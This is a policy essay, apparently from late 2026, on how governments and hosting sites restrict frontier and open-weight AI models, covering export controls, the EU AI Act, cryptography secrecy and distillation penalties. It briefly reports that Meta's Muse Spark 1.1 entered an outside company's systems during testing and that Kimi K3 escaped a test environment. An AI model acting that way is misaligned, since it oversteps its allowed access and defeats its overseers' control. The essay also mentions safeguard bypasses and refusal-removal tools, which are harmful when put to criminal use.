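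Graylin and Rosenwasser think this was already happening. Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as free of borders. They call the release a response to the order, but Z.ai must have trained the model before then, so the order influenced at most its timing and advertising. They also note that Chinese open-weight models' share of use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, grew from under 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent among the top models in 2026. Low prices explain much of that growth, and the order came too late to have caused most of it.

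### Did the restrictions reduce harm?

Nobody has published evidence that the June order prevented an attack. To prevent one, the order would have had to stop someone who knew how to get past Fable 5's safeguards, intended to use it for a crime, and couldn't get the same help from another model. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were still available. Anthropic said it knew of no bypass that had led to a harmful result, although it had had only three days to notice one.

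The order may have been useful even though there was no known attack. If the weakness was as serious as the government feared, an intelligence service could have used it quietly, and a short shutdown while Anthropic built a better filter would have been reasonable. The new filter might also have prevented misuse after July. Measuring that would require comparing how often people got harmful help before and after the change, but three days of use in June provide very little data for the comparison.

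The costs are also unmeasured. Defenders lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and customers had to move their work to other models.

The case for Project Glasswing is stronger, because some of its benefits are visible. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws, which attackers can no longer use against anyone with an up-to-date browser. But those fixes came from giving defenders access, and Mozilla could have made them even if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone. Keeping the model from other people helped only if criminals would otherwise have exploited such flaws before defenders fixed them. That is plausible for a model this good at building exploits, but no comparable model was released without restrictions, so there is no case to test it against.

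Any protection these measures gave was temporary. By November, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks, and licence requirements on Anthropic could not affect people who had downloaded Kimi.

### Keeping a discovery secret

In December the US government faced a different problem, how to handle dangerous knowledge that AI had already produced. On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some current cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transactions and private messages secret (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, urged operators of its most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum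 computers.

The next day the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to go to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause, and added that officials feared China might steal the work. It was unclear whether every company had complied. On December 8 the NSA disputed such reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

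The companies' joint statement of December 5 (Anthropic, 2026) mentions no pause. Researchers at each company had independently found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and reported them to the government. The companies restricted access to the findings and chose not to publish their methods. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

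Anthropic had been more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two advances in attacking cryptographic methods. Neither affected systems in use, so publishing them helped other researchers without endangering anyone. The later weaknesses do affect systems in use, so publishing the methods before organisations replace the vulnerable cryptography could help attackers more than defenders.

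This kind of secrecy harms ordinary users much less than the June order did, because nobody loses a model they depend on. But it doesn't protect against someone who makes the same discovery. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, and two companies found some independently within months. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser in arguing that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

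A pause might still help if theft is the main danger, since a spy can't steal a method that nobody has worked out. But it could leave defenders unaware of which systems to replace first. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. A hospital that takes months to install an ordinary software fix will probably need longer, and the method would have to stay secret until the hospital had finished.

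## What can be restricted once a model can be downloaded?

When the US government objected to Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could switch it off the same evening because it controlled every copy. Moonshot gave up that control over Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, when it published the model's weights. Since then, governments that want to limit its use have had to act on someone else, such as websites that share the model, companies that rent out computers, or businesses that build it into products.

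Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model is released, but only at the right chokepoints. Most other restrictions have the same limit. Many of those Washington has considered have little to do with crime, because the dispute over Kimi K3 was mainly about China.

### Eleven days in July

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on July 16. Within a week Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of breaking American rules to build it. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that he said Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand that American rules bar Chinese firms from buying, and had distilled Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale, switching between methods of access to avoid detection. Nvidia's chief executive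 disagreed with Kratsios, and Moonshot didn't respond to requests for comment.

Even if the second accusation is true, Moonshot had too little time with Fable 5 for it to account for most of Kimi K3. Fable 5 went on sale on June 9 and was offline from June 12 to July 1, so Moonshot could have used it for only about 18 days before launching Kimi K3. That is long enough to collect many answers for the last stages of training. Moonshot could have distilled older Claude models for longer.

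Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Sharma writes that the administration also reportedly considered putting Moonshot on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. American companies need a licence to supply a listed company. Sanctions could go further and forbid Americans to pay Moonshot at all, which would hurt its paid service, but neither measure would remove copies that have already been downloaded.

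Z.ai was already on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, when it released GLM-5.3, the most capable open-weight model for hacking at the time. The list restricts what Z.ai can buy from Americans, but it doesn't stop the rest of the world from downloading Z.ai's models.

On July 24, three days before Moonshot published the weights, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies issued a joint letter against broad restrictions on open models. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, and Anthropic did not sign. Sharma counts more than 230 signatories besides Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. By August 3 the total had passed 270.

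Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control and altered versions are hard to trace. But the signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can examine. They also warn that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure for the country. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

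That standard suits fraud and break-ins, which produce victims quickly enough for a government to adjust its rules, but not a biological attack, because the first demonstrated harm could be catastrophic.

Many signatories would also profit from open models. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* points out that Nvidia sells chips to everyone, while Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face build open models. But the signatories also include security companies whose researchers track the attackers. Palo Alto Networks signed a few days before its team described the hacker in Zhuhai who used DeepSeek. CrowdStrike signed too, and in November its chief executive, George Kurtz, warned that frontier capability was now available to anyone "with no guardrails". Someone can think open-weight models are dangerous and still expect a ban to hurt defenders more than criminals.

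### Before the weights come out

The best time to restrict a model is before its developer publishes it, because delaying release then still holds back every copy. A government can ask for tests first, and the Trump administration runs a voluntary safety review for the most capable models. The review apparently excludes open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies.

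The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers are exempt from the first two requirements if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and basic information about its design and use. Publication already gives outsiders much of the information these two requirements cover.

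This partial exemption ends if the model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing a systemic risk. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher. As a rough guide, training takes six operations per weight in use for every token of text. A model that uses 100 billion weights at a time and trains on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the European threshold.

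The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Openness doesn't remove these duties because, although it can replace paperwork, it can't make a dangerous model harmless. The Act's preamble adds that early notice is especially valuable for models that developers plan to release openly, because safety measures are harder to apply after release.

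Kimi K3 may not qualify even for the partial exemption. Its licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate separate terms with Moonshot, and a licence with that kind of condition isn't free and open-source under the Commission's 2025 guidelines. The Commission can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model from the European market. A fine might matter to a company with European customers, but a withdrawal order can't remove copies from private machines.

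### MacCarthy's case for one standard

MacCarthy wants the American review to cover both open and closed models, because publishing a model's weights doesn't make it safer. His best example is Meta, whose closed Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during testing. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version, and it would be odd if that plan excused the newer model from tests the older one would face. Security researchers say Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, though it didn't enter anyone else's systems.

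A government review can test an open model with its refusals removed. OpenAI tested a deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss before release, and a government could do the same and base its decision on the result. This answers the objection that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its refusals. MacCarthy replies to that objection that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, but this reply is weak because the developer of a closed model can notice and respond.

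MacCarthy accepts that a review has little effect unless the government can ban a model that fails. Critics reply that only law-abiding people would obey a ban. MacCarthy quotes the AI journalist Tony Peng, who argues that weights spread around the world within minutes and that criminals abroad would simply download them. MacCarthy answers that people say the same about gun laws, which he credits with improving public safety. He adds that most users get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on computers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. American law can reach all of these companies.

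MacCarthy compares open-weight models to guns, pirated films and images of child abuse. The gun comparison is poor because police can remove a gun by seizing it, while a model file can have thousands of copies. The other two fit better. Bans on sharing pirated films and images of child abuse haven't eliminated them, but have made them harder to find and riskier to distribute. Unlike images of child abuse, though, open-weight models have many lawful users.

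To see why that matters, suppose 1,000 criminals and 50,000 businesses would use a certain model. A ban stops 600 of the criminals and 49,000 of the businesses, while the other 400 criminals find a copy elsewhere. Peng's objection is then too strong, because most of the criminals gave up. But the ban also stopped about 82 businesses for each criminal. If each deterred criminal would have stolen $100,000 and each blocked business has to spend an extra $2,000 on another model, the ban prevents $60 million in losses and costs businesses $98 million.

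The ban would fail that test for ordinary crime. If the same model gave expert help with a biological weapon, even a small reduction in the number of people who could get it might justify the $98 million. MacCarthy's argument is therefore strongest for the dangers least like everyday cybercrime. It also works best for models that haven't been released, because if Meta never publishes a model, the 400 persistent criminals can't get it unless someone steals it.

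MacCarthy recognises that American law can't do this to a developer in Beijing. He hopes for narrow cooperation with China on shared dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would require any model sold in the United States to pass the tests. Moonshot would then have a reason to cooperate, as long as it valued its American customers more than the freedom to release models without review.

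### What Hugging Face removes

Once a model has been published, restrictions are easiest to apply at hosting sites, since most people look for models there. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported for Transformer, in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, that in early October the site took down one altered model whose creator had openly marketed it for attacks. But in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, and many were still there in November. Some of these were also advertised for attacks, and others came from the creator of the removed model.

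The company didn't explain why it had removed one and left the rest. Its policy is hard to apply partly because it depends on what a model is designed for. A model that never refuses might be useful to a novelist, a security tester or an extortionist, and its creator can satisfy the wording of the policy by changing the model's description. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the tool just turns a model into "an answering machine".

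The site could instead test the most popular altered models for hacking ability, and might ask people who want the strongest ones to identify themselves. Legitimate security testers would lose some privacy and time. A determined criminal could give a false name, get a copy from another site or alter the original model without help. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can do this themselves, but considers that different from offering such models to everyone. Removing the models from the site would mainly stop people who lack the skill or patience to look elsewhere, a group that probably includes many would-be fraudsters.

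Nvidia has moved to buy Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. The purchase would let Nvidia decide which models the site carries while also profiting from the chips that run them. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep most of the models available, but its reputation could suffer if one were used in a serious attack.

### Companies that rent out computers

Cloud companies matter most for the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Few criminals own a machine that can hold this in working memory. A cloud company could check the identity of anyone who rents enough machines to run a model of this size. Such customers are few and spend a lot, so the checks would be a small burden on lawful users.

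But criminals can rent from a company in another country, pay with someone else's account or use a smaller model that runs on a good personal computer. To catch those who rent, a cloud company would have to inspect what its customers are running, which would undermine the privacy that attracts hospitals and banks to open-weight models.

Other cloud businesses run the model themselves and sell access to it, so they can watch for abuse. The administration has considered an executive order that would make them liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order would probably lead them to drop these models altogether. Airbnb says it runs its few Chinese models only through approved providers in the United States, so it would then have to replace Alibaba's Qwen, which powers its customer-service agent. A fraudster with a private copy of Qwen could keep using it.

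### What the government buys

Governments have the clearest power over their own purchases. A December 2025 defence law required DeepSeek's models to be removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek from all federal civilian agencies' computer systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, has proposed a bill to extend this ban to every AI model from a foreign adversary.

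Sharma notes that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through government purchasing, and that a ban on downloads might not be lawful. The 1977 emergency-powers law behind most American sanctions, for instance, protects the import of "information or informational materials", and a court might decide that model weights qualify. Purchasing rules avoid this problem because nobody has a right to sell software to the Pentagon.

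These rules protect agencies from two dangers. DeepSeek's own online service gives the company access to officials' requests, and a private copy might contain hidden behaviour that ordinary tests don't find. Banning the online service deals with the first danger with little disruption, since an agency can choose another supplier. Banning private copies is harder to justify without evidence of hidden behaviour, and harder to enforce because agencies don't always know what their contractors' software contains. In September Reuters found that a government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

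None of this obstructs a criminal, who isn't bidding for a government contract.

### The House report and the disclosure plan

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on November 20, after seven months of investigating how American companies use Chinese models. They requested documents from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Their five findings were:

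1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose them for their low cost, adaptability and near-frontier performance, and no American open-weight model competes at the same price.
3. Much of the apparent Chinese progress depends on abilities extracted from American models.
4. China gives models away as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and has begun to charge for them.
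5. The risks are rising as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

Precise estimates of how far open-weight models have spread are hard to trust because no register exists that could confirm them. For example, a letter from Senator Cotton's office to the Commerce Secretary cites one report's estimate that nearly 80 percent of American start-ups build applications on Chinese models.

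Four of the five findings concern competition and dependence more than crime. To support the fifth, the two committees' chairmen cite South Korea, where an attacker breached several of the largest banks and other financial firms within days in late September and early October. Public reports say the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The South Korean case is stronger evidence of harm than the Zhuhai case, where manual attacks caused all the confirmed damage.

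The chairmen also write that it's no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in hacking, because GLM-5.3 matched an American model from five months earlier. That gap is only a month shorter, and it is within the range the British testers had already measured in July.

The report makes 12 recommendations, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, testing those models systematically, and creating an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models inside a product. Such a list would be useful whoever made the models. If researchers found that a model leaked customers' data, a water company could check in minutes whether any of its software relied on that model.

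The chairmen also recommended an American open-weight initiative, asking President Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing and to have agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. This could reduce dependence on China, but it wouldn't reduce crime, because criminals can download an American model as easily as a Chinese one. If the programme produced more capable models than Chinese companies would have published, it might help criminals as well as businesses.

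Two days earlier, Reuters had reported that the Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed a milder measure, which would make companies say on their websites whether they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Officials hoped to discourage use without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing, though it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Publishing a notice costs almost nothing, but a company might switch to a more expensive model to avoid bad publicity, even if its Chinese one were safe. Customers would learn which country a model came from but little about how well the company protects their data, and criminals would not publish a notice.

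### Chips and distillation

Restrictions on chips and distillation can't affect models that are already public, but they may delay the next ones. Since November 19, an American rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been able to rent Nvidia chips in other countries. The Business Times reported in November that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

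Moonshot might therefore release a model in July 2027 instead of January. That would give defenders more time, but criminals would keep the models they have, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the rule doesn't apply to open-weight developers elsewhere, such as Meta and Mistral. Smuggling will weaken it further. The rule also hurts Nvidia, foreign data centres and Chinese customers who want the chips for ordinary work.

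Distillation is harder to control because honest companies do it too, for instance to make a small, cheap model that handles one task well. The July letter's signatories ask governments to punish unlawful extraction without restricting the technique. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The House committees describe networks of fraudulent accounts that collected those models' answers.

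A bill by Representative Bill Huizenga on AI model copying would have the government identify offenders and consider blacklisting or sanctioning them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*.

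How much these penalties would slow open-weight models depends on how much those models rely on distillation, which Reuters' sources disagreed about in November. One American official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Developers of closed models can also act without a new law, by checking customers more carefully and closing suspicious accounts. Some legitimate customers will then face delays or lose access by mistake. The same checks might catch criminals who use Claude or ChatGPT, so this is the only measure against distillation that could also reduce crime directly.

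### Crime or competition?

The table separates the measures by what they are mainly for.

| Measure | Main aim | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's ban on models designed for attacks | Preventing crime | In force, unevenly applied |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Preventing large-scale harm | In force |
| Ban on DeepSeek in federal civilian systems | Protecting government from Chinese influence and spying | In force since October |
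| Licences for chips that serve Chinese companies remotely | Slowing Chinese AI | In force since November 19 |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | Reducing dependence on China | Under discussion in November |
| Penalties for distillation | Protecting American developers | Passed a House committee in April |
| Sanctions or blacklisting of Moonshot | Punishing distillation and chip violations | Threatened in July, not imposed by mid-November |

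A measure can also serve a secondary aim, as the chip rule may do by delaying more capable models. But the measures in the last five rows will not work well as a policy on cybercrime, because they depend on where a model comes from. An extortionist can use Meta's Muse Spark Open instead of Kimi K3, and a company can use Kimi K3 for harmless work such as sorting delivery orders.

The threats against Moonshot had produced little by the end of the year. Reuters reported on November 18 that American officials had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company. The next day, Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and was notably warm towards China. By then, Moonshot had released a stronger model. In early December, the Washington Sun reported, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill. It was also considering three proposals to let the government block dangerous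 models, but none had become law.

Beijing may restrict the models first. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open ones. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national-security offences. *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) adds that Beijing was considering controls on training data and chip designs as well as model weights.

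The details are uncertain, and any limits might apply only to future models. A group of Chinese legal experts had proposed three tiers in May. Developers would only have to register basic open-source tools, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay private or inside China. This resembles MacCarthy's plan for a review backed by the power to block a release. Unlike Washington, the Chinese government could enforce such a system on Moonshot before it publishes a model.

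Chinese officials would have different motives, however. They want to keep valuable technology at home, and two of Reuters' sources said the officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China. A rule written for those reasons might keep a powerful model from foreign criminals, but it would also take cheap models away from foreign hospitals and start-ups, and might do nothing about criminals inside China. The discussions had not stopped any major release by November. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 less than three weeks after news of the meetings came out, and published the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights in early November.
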